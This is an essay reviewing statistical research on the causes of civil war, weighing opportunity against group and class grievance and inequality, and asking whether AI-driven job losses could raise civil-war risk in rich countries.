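| Economic growth one percentage point faster | 4.0% |
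| Income per head halved | 5.3% |
| Population doubled | 5.5% |
| Ethnic and religious diversity doubled | 6.7% |
| Young men's share of the population doubled | 19.7% |

Countries that have had a civil war are also much more likely to have another. The risk was 14.2% ten years after a war and still 8.6% after twenty. Collier and colleagues found no statistically significant link between civil war and political rights or any of the inequality measures they tried.

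Both teams find that lower income raises the odds of war, but they disagree about how much. Halving income raises the odds by about 72% in Fearon and Laitin's version with logged income, but by only about 16% in the 2009 study. The 2009 estimate may be smaller partly because Collier and colleagues also control for growth and years of peace, which are related to income. Their income result is also statistically weaker. It is significant only at the looser 10% level, and it loses significance when they use Uppsala's list of wars or compare each country only with itself.

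The causation could also run the other way, since the threat of war drives away investment and makes a country poorer. Collier and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the part of income that they could predict from geography: distance from Washington, access to a seaport and how much of the country is tropical. The estimated effect of income more than doubled. This supports the idea that low income leads to war, but the method assumes that geography affects war only through income. Tropical countries could be prone to war for other reasons, such as forests that hide rebels or a different colonial history.

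### Is feasibility enough?

Income and growth could affect motive as well as opportunity, so Collier and colleagues looked for factors that affect opportunity alone. Their best example is the military protection that France gave its former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa until the late 1990s. They estimate that these countries had a 2.6% risk of civil war over five years, compared with the 8.2% implied by their other characteristics. French troops made a rebellion less likely to succeed, but it is hard to see how they would have reduced people's grievances. Fearon and Laitin found a similar gap before 1990, when civil wars began at a rate of 0.65 per 100 country-years in the former French colonies and 2.4 in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa.

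Their other two examples, mountains and young men, are less convincing. Had Nepal been flat, its estimated risk of civil war would have been 3.5% instead of 7%. But the effect of mountains is not statistically significant in the 2009 study (p = 0.14), although it was in Fearon and Laitin's. The effect of young men is also uncertain (p = 0.12). Collier and colleagues acknowledge that both effects could reflect motive, since mountain regions may be unusually poor and older people may exploit the young.

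They nevertheless combine these estimates to show how much feasibility could matter. A hypothetical country under French protection, with no mountains and half the usual share of young men, would have a 0.6% risk of civil war over five years. The risk would be 32.9% for a country without French protection that had twice the usual share of young men and was as mountainous as Nepal.

They then go further and imagine a territory divided into five small countries, all with conditions that favour rebels, and put the chance of a war somewhere in it at 99.8%. This figure is an arithmetic mistake. They give each country a 28.5% risk, which leaves a 71.5% chance of peace. The chance that all five stay peaceful is 0.715 to the fifth power, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one war is about 81%. (Raising 0.285 to the fifth power by mistake produces their number.)

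The correction matters because the hypothesis is that rebellion *will* occur where it is feasible. Even with conditions so favourable to rebels, each of these countries would more likely than not stay at peace for five years. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of war over twenty years would be about 74%, so feasibility could still be the most important factor. But something else must help determine which of these countries have a war and when.

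### The dispute over rebel finance

If rebels need a lot of money, wars should be more common where money is easy to take. Collier and Hoeffler measured how easy it was to take by exports of primary commodities (raw materials and crops) as a share of GDP. In an early draft, they called this share the strongest single influence on the risk of war. Collier, then at the World Bank, told *The New York Times* that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend", and newspapers around the world reported the finding.

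The link between commodity exports and civil war has not held up well. Fearon and Laitin found no effect of commodity exports in their own data. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (2005), Fearon then reanalyzed Collier and Hoeffler's data by single years instead of five-year periods. Fewer cases had missing figures, so he could include up to 73 wars instead of 52, and the effect of commodities largely disappeared. The effects of income, growth and population remained.

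Fearon also objected to using commodity exports as a measure of rebels' access to funding. The measure leaves out diamonds and drugs, the products best known for funding rebels, and consists mainly of oil and cash crops. Rebels can rarely make large profits from those without controlling ports or a national distribution network. He still thinks better funding probably makes civil war more likely.

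Collier and colleagues found the effect again in their larger 2009 data set, with the highest risk where commodity exports were about a quarter of GDP. But the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and it weakened when they filled in missing data to include all 84 wars on their list. They attribute this to unreliable export figures in countries such as Afghanistan and Cambodia, where rebels lived partly off smuggling. That may be right, but it supports Fearon's complaint about the measure. The idea that rebels need money remains very plausible, even though this evidence for it is weak.

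### What does low income stand for?

Fearon and Laitin treat income mainly as a sign of state capacity, while Collier and Hoeffler originally emphasised that low incomes make rebels cheap to recruit. Collier and colleagues now say both explanations could be true.

In the past, countries with strong states have usually also had well-paid work, so either explanation would give much the same forecast. AI could change that if it took many people's jobs while GDP kept growing. The government would have a larger economy to tax and could pay for more police, but people without work would have less to lose by fighting. If Fearon and Laitin are right that income matters because it reflects the strength of the state, the risk of civil war should stay low. If poor countries have more wars mainly because recruits are cheap, the risk could rise even as the country got richer. The finding that growth reduces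 risk has the same problem, because Collier and colleagues explain it partly by the jobs that growth creates.

Some evidence suggests that the supply of recruits matters. Collier and colleagues cite a study of the Niger delta in which people's own economic circumstances, more than their group's grievances, seemed to determine whether they joined rebels. But Fearon and Laitin found that the share of young men in the population and boys' secondary schooling predicted war less well than income did. If a supply of cheap recruits were the main explanation, these measures should have predicted war better.

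A more direct test compares countries with the same income but different governments. Fearon (2011), in *State Fragility, Governance Indicators, and the Risk of Civil Conflict*, used published ratings of how well countries are governed. Countries with worse ratings than their income would suggest had a significantly greater risk of civil war in the next five to ten years. This is good evidence that government quality matters separately from wages. Its main weakness is that raters may give low scores to countries where they already see trouble coming.

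Other researchers have measured state capacity by taxation, bureaucracy and military strength, and have consistently found less of it in countries prone to war, according to *State Capacity, Insurgency and Civil War* (Koren and Sarbahi, 2017). Koren and Sarbahi add their own measure, the amount of electric light that satellites detect at night. The state usually supplies the electricity in poor countries, so light roughly indicates where the state is present. They found that light had medium to high correlations with tax revenue in Brazil, government jobs in Ghana and health centres in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh.

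When night-time light is added to Fearon and Laitin's regression for 1992 to 1999, countries with less light have more civil wars, and income no longer has a significant effect. We would expect this if income had been a proxy for state capacity. But economists also use night-time light to measure wealth, especially in countries with poor statistics. Income may have lost its effect because light measures it better, in which case the result would not favour either explanation.

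Koren and Sarbahi also divided the world into squares about 55 km across and found the opposite pattern within countries. Wars were more likely to begin in the better-lit squares, even after they allowed for local population and economic output. This seems to count against the theory that rebels hide in remote areas, but rebels may simply live in the hills and attack where there are police stations and offices. Koren and Sarbahi suggest this explanation and two others: local people may resist a state that is moving into their area, or political elites who used to cooperate may fall out. A split among elites is close to what Heath expects from AI, although Koren and Sarbahi's case studies of such splits come mainly from sub-Saharan Africa.

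None of these tests measures unemployment. Kubo, in *Do Men Rebel because the State Is Weak?*, suggests using unemployment, especially among young men, to separate the two explanations, but neither Fearon and Laitin nor Collier and colleagues report trying this. Their studies therefore cannot show what happens when people lose their jobs while the state remains strong. Research on sudden losses of income comes closer to answering that question.

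### Different lists and different kinds of war

Researchers often disagree about when civil wars began. Bleaney and Dimico (2009), in *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars*, compared five widely used lists of civil wars and found an average correlation of only 0.42 between the onsets they recorded, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The lists match more closely on whether a war was under way in a given year, with an average correlation of about 0.72. Bleaney and Dimico found that low income, a large population, mountains and ethnic diversity were associated with war on all five lists. The diversity result conflicts with Fearon and Laitin's. Years at war depend on both how often wars start and how long they last, but Bleaney and Dimico found no significant difference between the causes of the two for four of the five lists. The link between low income and war is therefore one of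 the more reliable findings in this field, while the claim that diversity makes no difference is less reliable.

Fearon and Laitin's results changed little when they used other lists of civil wars, or when they left out wars that killed fewer than 5,000 people. But their main analysis combined revolutionary wars, in which rebels want to take over the central government, with secessionist wars, in which they want to leave the country. Kubo analyzed the two types separately and found that low income, recent independence and political instability raised the risk of both. Population and oil were significant only for secessionist wars, and mountains were significant for only one of the two types. Kubo also notes that the oil result depends heavily on Russia and Indonesia, which together had nine of the wars in the data.

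A war over AI would presumably be revolutionary, since people who lose their jobs to AI live all over a country and have no territory to separate. Kubo's result for revolutionary wars is therefore more relevant than the result for all civil wars. The Gini coefficient had no significant effect on secessionist wars, but more unequal countries had somewhat more revolutionary wars (p = 0.085). This association became significant at the usual 5% level when Kubo dropped variables that seemed to have no effect, but in the full model it disappeared when Kubo used a statistical method designed for rare events. Kubo admits that the evidence is not strong. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from the absence of an overall effect that inequality is irrelevant to the kind of war Heath describes.

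Kubo objects more broadly that opportunity alone cannot easily explain why the vast majority of people in Russia and Indonesia never rebelled. The fighting came from particular places, such as Chechnya, East Timor and Aceh, where many people saw themselves as a separate nation under someone else's rule. A country's average income or Gini coefficient cannot explain why those places rebelled while the rest of the country did not.

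## The case that grievance matters when it follows group lines

Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015) estimate in *Triangulating horizontal inequality* that the average Chechen had less than a quarter of the average Russian income in the early 1990s. Chechens were less than 1% of Russia's population, so their poverty hardly affected the country's Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between individuals. Researchers who study inequality between groups think earlier studies found so little effect of grievance because they missed gaps like this between the groups that fight civil wars.

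*Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug, 2013) blames the earlier null results on measures that mostly use data about individuals. *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (Østby, 2008) had already argued that it was premature to dismiss inequality on that evidence. Both works distinguish vertical inequality, among individuals or households, from horizontal inequality, between groups such as ethnic groups or regions.

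Two invented countries show the difference. In both, half the people earn $10,000 a year and half earn $30,000, and the population is split evenly between Northerners and Southerners.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners who earn $10,000 | 50% | 90% |
| Southerners who earn $10,000 | 50% | 10% |
| Average Northerner's income | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Average Southerner's income | $20,000 | $28,000 |
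| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A study using the Gini coefficient would treat these countries as equally unequal. But a Northern politician in country B could tell voters that the South is keeping them poor, and point to evidence. The same speech would make little sense in country A, where poor Northerners have rich Northern neighbours and there are just as many poor Southerners.

Group inequality might also make rebellion easier to organise. Everyone in a poor group may gain if a rebellion succeeds, but each person is usually safer letting others fight. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, argue that ethnic groups can overcome this problem because their members already have social networks and a shared identity, and are often willing to punish people who don't do their part. If so, the objection that almost every country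 has plenty of aggrieved people is somewhat weaker, because fewer countries have a large aggrieved group that can act together.

### Mapping the wealth of ethnic groups

This idea is hard to test because few governments publish incomes by ethnic group, and household surveys are especially scarce in countries at war. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch instead combined two maps. One divides the world into squares, one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and estimates each square's economic output in 1990. The other shows where each politically relevant ethnic group lives. To estimate a group's output per person, they added up the output inside its territory and divided it by the number of people there. In Yugoslavia, this method correctly shows the Slovenes and Croats as rich and the Albanians of Kosovo as poor.

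They then looked at which groups rebelled between 1991 and 2005. There were only 52 onsets in 6,438 group-years (one group observed for one year). They measured inequality as [ln(g/G)]², where g is the group's income per head and G is the country's. This is zero for a group with exactly average income, and it rises as the group gets either poorer or richer. In their main model, each unit adds 1.73 to the log of the odds of rebellion, which implies the following:

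| Group's income compared with the country's average | Odds of rebellion compared with an average group |
|---|---|
| 20% lower, or 25% higher | 1.09 times |
| Half, or double | 2.3 times |
| A third, or triple | 8.1 times |

A group's odds of rebelling change little with a moderate income gap but a great deal with an extreme one, though this is partly because the researchers chose a squared measure of the gap. Groups with no share of executive power also had about 3.2 times the odds of rebelling, whatever their income.

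The main model leaves out groups of fewer than 500,000 people because the economic map is too coarse to measure them well. The estimated effect of inequality was statistically significant even with these groups included, but leaving them out nearly tripled it. The researchers also worried that earlier fighting had made some groups poor, but the result barely changed when they dropped every group that was already at war in 1990.

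Later evidence supports the finding about poor groups more strongly than the finding about rich ones. In 2015, Cederman and colleagues added household surveys and satellite images of night-time light to the economic map. Poor groups rebelled more often in the data from the map alone, the surveys alone and all the sources combined, but not in the data from night-time light alone. The effect for rich groups was significant only in the combined data. Some of the richest groups in that data, such as the Ijaw in Nigeria and the Bakongo in Angola, live in oil regions. Their territory probably looks rich because oil companies burn off gas there, but the people themselves are far from wealthy.

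The 2015 study also found that poverty mostly mattered for groups with no share of power. This suggests that a poor group with ministers in the cabinet is much less likely to fight, perhaps because it has another way to get what it wants.

### Comparing whole countries

Buhaug and colleagues tested whether group inequality could also explain which countries have civil wars. Their study covers 5,219 country-years from 1960 to 2005 and uses Uppsala's 25-death threshold. For economic inequality, they divided a country's average income by that of its poorest ethnic group. For political inequality, they divided the population of the largest group that the state discriminates against by the combined population of that group and the groups in power.

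Both measures predicted war. A country whose poorest group had half the average income had about 38% higher odds of a civil war starting than one whose poorest group had the average income. If the largest group facing discrimination was as big as the groups in power, the odds were about 90% higher than in a country without such discrimination. Neither the Gini coefficient nor having an unusually rich group had a significant effect on civil wars as a whole.

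The two kinds of inequality were associated with different kinds of war. Countries with very poor groups had more wars over territory, such as those in Chechnya and Kosovo. Very poor groups are usually small, so they have a better chance of breaking away than of taking over the government. Political discrimination was associated with ethnic wars over who governs, such as the African National Congress's struggle against apartheid in South Africa. The estimated annual risk of such a war was less than 0.3% in countries with very little discrimination and 1.3% in those with a great deal.

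These results held when Buhaug and colleagues switched to Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars, where high levels of either kind of inequality roughly doubled the risk. But when they removed the most unequal cases (Argentina, Russia and, in some years, Thailand), the effect of having a poor group shrank considerably for civil wars as a whole, though it grew stronger for wars over territory.

After the researchers added the group measures, low income predicted civil war slightly better than before. Their evidence therefore supports an explanation that includes both group grievances and opportunity.

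A bigger limitation for the question about AI is that both studies estimated group wealth from a single year, 1990. They can show that countries with poor ethnic groups have more wars, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens when a group suddenly becomes poorer. Jung (2019), in *The Motivating and Mobilizing Effect of Inequality on Civil Conflict*, makes the related criticism that the 2011 study and others like it do not compare each country or group with itself over time, so a lasting feature such as colonial history could explain both the poverty and the war. Buhaug and colleagues did run comparisons over time, but these add little evidence about the effect of group wealth because their measure of it never changes.

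### How well does group inequality forecast war?

To see how well their measures forecast war, Buhaug and colleagues fitted two models to data from 1960 to 1999 and used them to predict where civil wars would start among 130 countries between 2000 and 2009. One model used the Gini coefficient and ethnic diversity, and the other used the group measures. Both included income, population, democracy and recent war.

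The researchers converted each model's annual risk, p, into a ten-year risk with the formula 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. They counted a model as predicting war in a country if the ten-year risk was at least 50%, equivalent to an annual risk of about 6.7%.

| | Gini and diversity | Group inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted wars | 4 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Missed wars | 22 | 18 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9 |
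| Area under the curve | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The study's text gives the group model's success rate as 44%, but 8 correct predictions out of 26 is 31%. The researchers seem to have divided the 8 by the 18 misses. Their figure for the other model, 15%, is right.

The area under the curve is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the 50% cut-off. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that went on to have a war than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts 1. Of 100 such pairs of countries, the Gini model would rank about 73 correctly and the group model about 76.

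This improvement is small and may be partly luck. With only 26 wars to predict, each score has a standard error of about 0.06 by the usual approximation, twice the gap between the scores. The gap itself is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because both models ranked the same countries. Most of the forecasting power evidently comes from variables the models share, such as income and population. The test gives some support to the idea that group inequality contains information the Gini coefficient lacks, but it does not show that group inequality is the main difference between countries at war and countries at peace. Better forecasts would also not prove that exclusion causes war, since governments choose whom to exclude and may choose groups they already fear.

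The group model's forecasts for individual countries were mixed. It doubled the estimated risk for Russia, which did have a new onset, but also raised the risk for Yugoslavia, which had none. The United States had the lowest forecast, 17%, of any country that later had a "civil war" in the data. But that onset was the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had nothing to do with inequality between American ethnic groups.

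### Class inequality and non-ethnic wars

People who lose their jobs to AI would have more in common with a social class than with an ethnic group, so the most relevant civil wars are those in which rebels do not fight for an ethnic group. These made up 86 of the 183 onsets in Buhaug and colleagues' data, and nearly all were attempts to change or overthrow the government. The risk of such a war did rise with the Gini coefficient. The regression coefficient was 0.024 per point on the 100-point Gini scale, with a standard error of 0.011, so a country ten points more unequal would have about 1.27 times the relative risk (e to the power 0.24), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.02 to 1.58.

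Ten points is a very large change. Suppose a country has a Gini coefficient of 40, and a share f of its people, chosen at random, lose all their income while everyone else keeps theirs. On the scale from 0 to 1, the new coefficient is

f + (1 − f) × 0.40

To reach 0.50, f has to be one-sixth, which means one person in six would have to lose all their income, with no benefits and no new job, to raise the relative risk by 27%. A country that started with a 1% risk of such a war over ten years would then have a risk of about 1.3%. Inequality would rise less if the government paid unemployment benefits, and more if the lost wages went to the owners of AI companies. The calculation also assumes that a sudden rise in inequality has the same effect as a long-standing difference between countries. That could easily be wrong, because people may react more strongly to losing an income than to never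 having had one.

It is also unclear how far to trust the Gini result. With Fearon and Laitin's list of larger wars, the estimate was almost the same, at 0.022, but the standard error more than doubled, to 0.024, so the result was no longer significant. Any effect is harder to detect with fewer wars, so this does not contradict the original finding, but the evidence is weaker for the kind of war Heath describes than for smaller conflicts.

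*The inequality–conflict nexus re-examined* (Bartusevičius 2014) provides the best support for a link between class inequality and war. Bartusevičius studied 77 "popular rebellions", in which ordinary people took part and the rebels drew support across ethnic lines. The civil wars in El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru are examples. Countries with more unequal incomes or schooling had more of these rebellions. Both measures of inequality predicted them better than average income did, and average income had no significant effect once he controlled for inequality. This nearly reverses Fearon and Laitin's result for all civil wars and suggests they may have missed an effect of inequality by combining ethnic and non-ethnic wars.

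But the doctoral thesis behind that article, *The Inequality–Conflict Nexus Re-Examined*, contains a result much less favourable to Heath. Bartusevičius (2013) looked only at countries that already had a political conflict and examined which of those conflicts turned violent. Inequality did not help to predict this. The factors that did were a recent or current armed conflict with someone else, a large share of young people, a large displaced population, and a state whose military resources were either scarce or abundant. Inequality may therefore help to start disputes but do little to turn them into wars. If so, it would help explain why workers displaced by AI feel wronged and organise, but not why they take up arms.

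Houle (2016), in *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, found no discernible effect of class inequality on civil war in 128 developing countries between 1960 and 2008. He thinks two effects cancel out. Inequality makes people fight over who gets what, but rulers of unequal countries also do less to weaken their own armies. Strong armies are better at defeating rebels and at overthrowing the government, and he found that unequal countries did have more coups. If this is right, extreme inequality can be politically dangerous without leading to civil war. The implications for rich democracies are less clear, because they rarely have coups and have strong armies whether or not they are unequal.

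Ethnic divisions may also affect whether class divisions lead to conflict. *Ethnicity, class, and civil war* (2016) uses data from over 100 countries to argue that class conflict is more likely where inequality is low between ethnic groups and high within them. Where the gaps between groups are large, people tend to organise by ethnicity instead. By this reasoning, the large income gaps between racial groups in the United States make a class war less likely there, but could make racial conflict more likely.

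### A forecast of 21% for the United States

In *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality and Its Impact on Civil War Outbreak* (2025), Radatz and Baten combined inequality in income, land and height into one index for 193 countries from 1810 to 2010. Height is useful for periods without income data because poor children who eat badly and get little medical care grow up shorter. Radatz and Baten found that more unequal countries had more civil wars, and concluded from a further statistical test that inequality was a cause. In a University of Tübingen press release, *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war* (2025), Baten said that rising inequality had increased the risk of civil war in the United States from 10% to 21%.

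This figure is hard to believe. The study counts wars by decade, so 21% is presumably the risk over ten years. The average country in Fearon and Laitin's data, which includes poor and unstable countries, had about an 18% chance of a civil war starting in ten years. Baten's figure would put the present-day United States at higher risk than that, even though his threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year is at least as strict as theirs. Fearon and Laitin's estimate for a rich country was only about 1%. America's large population, which raises the estimated risk in both studies, may explain some of the difference, but it cannot explain a gap this wide.

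An earlier version of the project also reached a different conclusion about rich countries. *Measuring multidimensional inequality and conflict in Africa and in a global comparison* (Radatz and Baten, 2022), a conference abstract with data on 116 countries, reported that inequality had a much larger effect in poor countries and was "no longer significant" in very rich ones. If that is still true in the larger data set, it undermines the forecast for the United States. The overall finding that inequality is associated with civil war is more credible, because it is based on two centuries of wars in countries at every level of income.

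### Would displaced workers form such a group?

The strongest evidence in this field concerns ethnic groups that are poor, shut out of power, or both. Northern Ireland's Catholics are the best-known example in a rich democracy. This evidence would apply to AI only if job losses fell mainly on one such group, or if displaced workers became one.

In the United States, exposure to AI rises with education and income, according to the Pew study that Heath cites. But graduates differ greatly from the groups that rebelled in the studies of ethnic inequality. They belong to every ethnic group, live all over the country and are well represented in government. They also have above-average incomes, so their first losses would bring them closer to the national average and make the country more equal by the measures used here. Exposure is also not the same as job loss, as McCrory's unemployment figures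 showed.

The losses could still be concentrated in particular regions, since many graduate jobs are in large cities. But by the 2011 estimates, a region whose income fell from the national average to 20% below it would have only about 9% higher odds of rebellion. Its income would have to fall by about half for the odds to double. These figures probably overstate the danger, because they are for ethnic groups with their own territory, many of which had wanted independence for generations. A war of secession by San Francisco or London over lost programming jobs seems very unlikely.

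Race is the American division that most resembles the ethnic divisions in these studies. White and Asian Americans are more likely to have degrees than Black and Hispanic Americans, so if AI mostly displaced graduates, the income gaps between these groups would probably narrow at first. The gaps could widen later if AI-controlled robots displaced manual workers, or if the profits from AI went mainly to people who already owned shares.

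Job loss could also make an existing group more likely to fight, without making it poorer than other groups. Jung (2025), in *The motivating and mobilizing effects of inequality on civil conflict*, matched census data on 115 million people to the conflict records of 221 ethnic groups. Groups with higher unemployment were more likely to start armed conflicts, even when their total income was the same. Jung argues that a group needs rich members to pay for a rebellion and poor members to fight in it, and that unemployment makes fighters cheaper to hire. This resembles Heath's alliance between professionals with money and workers with little to lose, except that the rich and poor in Jung's study already share an ethnic identity.

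The size of this effect is uncertain. The abstract of Jung's 2019 working paper implies that a group had about a 0.4% chance of starting a conflict in the average observation, but the introduction implies about 0.04%. Researchers also disagree about which kind of inequality matters. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that several other studies found that inequality within ethnic groups, rather than between them, drives conflict, but they reply that those studies combine surveys that are hard to compare. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, a review of the quantitative research, calls the support for a link between inequality and violent conflict "far from unequivocal".

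Losing status may matter more to professionals than being poor. Buhaug and colleagues found that the odds of civil war were about 2.4 times as high in the year after an ethnic group lost political power. This is one of the few results here about a change in a group's position, and it fits Heath's idea that people who lose a privileged position are dangerous. But these groups had lost a share of government, which is different from losing a job. The effect was not significant for non-ethnic wars, and it largely disappeared when the researchers used the list of larger wars. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence*, also argue that individuals are moved to violence by how they see their own future. That fits Gurr's account of falling prospects, but much political violence falls far short of civil war.

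Displaced workers would most likely become part of an organised group through a political party. American graduates increasingly vote Democratic, and parties already have leaders, money and supporters who distrust the other side. If a Republican government backed AI companies while graduates lost their jobs, many graduates could see this as an attack on people like them. The studies of group inequality offer little guidance on how dangerous that would be, because they measured the wealth and power of ethnic groups, not parties. Parties differ from ethnic groups in that a party out of office can win the next election, as long as the government still holds fair ones.

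## Does a weak correlation mean that grievance has no effect?

Grievance can cause civil wars even if it correlates only weakly with them. Readers have often taken Fearon and Laitin's 2003 study to mean that grievances do not cause civil wars. When the political scientist Jacqueline Stevens read it this way in a 2012 op-ed, Fearon replied in *Grievances and civil war* (2012), on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. He agreed that anger at injustice motivates many rebels, and that many wars would not have happened without it. But the 2003 study asked what distinguishes countries that have civil wars from countries that do not, and a cause of war may not help answer that question.

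Part of the dispute is about what counts as a cause. In a passage that Buhaug and colleagues quote, Laitin calls ethnic grievances "commonly felt and latent" and says that only the factor that turns them into violence should count as an explanation. On this view, grievance is like oxygen, which every house fire needs but which does not explain why one house burned and the house next door did not.

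Fearon's reply also contains an argument that matters more for AI: governments partly decide how aggrieved people are.

### How governments can hide the effect of grievance

Fearon thinks rulers consider who could fight back when they choose whom to tax, exclude and mistreat. In his phrase, they "charge what the market will bear". Many governments treat the Roma terribly because the Roma can do little to threaten a rebellion, so a study that included them would record intense grievance and no war. A group that could start a war would probably get better treatment, so the study would record only mild grievance for that group.

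Researchers call this problem endogeneity: the outcome, or something else that affects the outcome, shapes the supposed cause. An invented example shows how much it can hide. Suppose that a group's risk of rebelling is its grievance multiplied by its capacity to rebel. (The numbers compare one group with another and are not probabilities.)

| | Grievance | Capacity | Risk | Risk if grievance doubles |
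|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Group A is ten times as aggrieved as group B but no more likely to rebel, so a researcher comparing them would find no correlation between grievance and rebellion. Yet doubling either group's grievance would double its risk of rebelling. If every government balanced grievance against capacity this exactly, controlling for capacity would not help, because no two groups would have the same capacity but different grievances.

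The example also hides the effect of capacity, since A and B have the same risk despite a tenfold difference in capacity. Real studies find that opportunity matters, so governments cannot be offsetting it completely. Suppose instead that group A's grievance is 5, which makes its risk 0.5. Now capacity predicts rebellion and grievance appears to prevent it, even though doubling a group's grievance still doubles its risk. If some grievances also arise for reasons unrelated to capacity, the overall pattern can look much like Fearon and Laitin's, with opportunity predicting war and grievance showing no clear relationship to it.

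Their results are therefore compatible with a large effect of grievance, and also with no effect. Fearon finds it "very plausible" that a rise in grievance with an outside cause would increase the risk of civil war on average. This is his judgement, and he doesn't estimate how large the increase would be.

Endogeneity can also exaggerate the effect of grievance. Fearon, Kasara and Laitin (2007), in *Ethnic Minority Rule and Civil War Onset*, tested the idea that people resent being ruled by a leader from an ethnic minority. Civil wars began in 2.05% of years under such leaders and 1.53% of other years. With the usual controls, the odds were about 34% higher under minority leaders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They warn that this estimate may be too low, because minorities may find it easier to reach high office where ethnic tensions are mild, as in Switzerland. But they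 also note that a minority afraid of the majority has more reason to hold on to power, as the Alawites did in Syria, which would make minority rule look more dangerous than it is.

For the same reason, Fearon finds it hard to interpret Cederman and colleagues' strong results for excluded ethnic groups. To measure the effect of grievance properly, researchers would need something that changed people's grievances but was unrelated to the existing risk of war. Fearon and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to find such a thing for minority rule, but they suggested looking at leaders who came to power more or less by accident, for example in a confused succession after a dictator died.

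### Would AI be an outside shock?

Job losses from AI would resemble such an accident more than most grievances in the historical data do. Companies would choose which workers to replace mainly based on what AI could do and what it cost, without considering who might rebel. These layoffs could therefore anger people whom governments have had good reason to keep content.

In the invented example, if both groups gain one unit of grievance, group A's risk rises by 0.1 and group B's by 1. Heath's displaced professionals resemble group B if money and contacts make people better able to rebel. So job loss from AI could still be dangerous even though inequality is a weak predictor of civil war. The weak correlation arose while governments had some control over who was aggrieved, and AI might reduce that control.

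Governments would still decide how to regulate AI and whether to tax the companies that profit from it, and they could pay people who lose their jobs. By Fearon's reasoning, we should expect them to be most generous to the people they have most reason to fear. If AI doubled group B's grievance and compensation then halved it, the risk of war would return to its original level. Compensation would work only if governments noticed the danger in time and had the money to respond, and it might not satisfy people who miss the status their jobs gave them, as a lawyer might.

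Doubling grievance may also do much less than double the risk. The example assumes that the two multiply, but on Fearon and Laitin's explanation, almost every country already has enough angry people to sustain a war, so more anger would add little. If that is why grievance fails to predict war, AI would make little difference, but it could make a large difference if the reason is that governments limit grievance where it is dangerous. We can't determine from cross-country comparisons which explanation is right.

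Even if the risk doubled, it would still be low in any one rich country. Fearon and colleagues have 1,155 country-years of data for the West, including Australia, New Zealand and Japan. There were two civil wars in that time, a rate of about 0.17% a year, or 1.7% over ten years. Doubling the rate would raise the ten-year risk to 3.4%. For that risk to reach 50%, the annual rate would have to rise about 39-fold.

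But there are many rich countries, and the warning is that one of them could have a civil war. The Western data amount to about 21 countries observed for 55 years. At the historical rate, there would be about a 31% chance of at least one war among 21 countries in a decade, and doubling the rate everywhere would raise it to 52%. These figures are probably too high for today, because the rate includes the years just after the Second World War, when these countries were far poorer. They are also very uncertain because they are based on only two wars. The 95% confidence interval for one country's ten-year risk runs from about 0.2% to 6%.

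### Poor data, slow measures and rare wars

Grievance could also look weaker than it is because researchers measure it badly. Nathan's (2005) critique of Collier and Hoeffler, *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, cites a study of 252 armed conflicts between 1946 and 2001. As many as 40% of them covered less than a tenth of the country. National Gini coefficients also reflect inequality in the rest of the country, which may have had little to do with the fighting.

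Data are often worst where wars are most common, while rich countries have good statistics and almost no wars. Roughly 40% of the wars in Collier and Hoeffler's study took place in Africa, but their source for GDP had no figure for almost a quarter of African country-years between 1950 and 1988. Inequality is harder to measure than GDP because researchers also need to know how income is distributed.

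Nathan also objects to treating repression purely as a grievance. Repression makes people angry, but it also frightens them and destroys rebel groups before they grow. In apartheid South Africa, decades of force against peaceful protesters helped persuade the African National Congress to take up arms in 1961. Elsewhere repression may have prevented a war. If these effects roughly cancel out, a regression will show that repression has no effect, even though it greatly raises the risk of war in some countries and greatly lowers it in others.

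Most studies also measure the level of inequality in a country, but the theory is often about change. The gap that Gurr described can open within a year, while the Gini coefficient usually moves slowly. A country that has been very unequal for a century may be calmer than a more equal one where many people have just lost their careers, yet a study of levels would rank the first as more aggrieved. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme, suggests in The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) that a change in how people perceive inequality may be more explosive than growth in inequality itself. If so, even a good measure of changing incomes would miss part of the cause.

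Civil wars are too rare for researchers to solve this problem well by comparing each country with itself over time. When Fearon and colleagues tried this with minority rule, its estimated effect grew from 1.44 times the odds of civil war to about 2.75 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.8 times, so minority rule could have slightly reduced the odds or increased them almost tenfold.

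This method also discards every country that never had a war, since it has no year in which a war began to compare with its other years. That left Fearon and colleagues with 2,697 of their 6,212 country-years, including at most two Western countries. Comparisons over time are the most relevant to a question about sudden change, but they contain almost no information about rich countries.

As a predictor, income has the same weakness. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, a working paper from a United Nations research institute, found that the average effects of income and population disappeared after controlling for fixed differences between countries and between years. The effects remained only in sub-Saharan Africa. Civil wars are clearly more common in poor countries, but there is much less evidence that a fall in income raises the risk in an otherwise stable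 country.

### Which predictors hold up?

Because results can depend on how researchers set up a study, Hegre and Sambanis (2006), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, took 88 variables from earlier studies and tested them with the same definition of civil war and the same years, while systematically varying the rest of the model. Civil war had robust relationships with:

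- low income and low economic growth
- a large population
- recent political instability and a mix of democratic and undemocratic institutions
- a small military and rough terrain
- neighbours that were undemocratic and prone to war.

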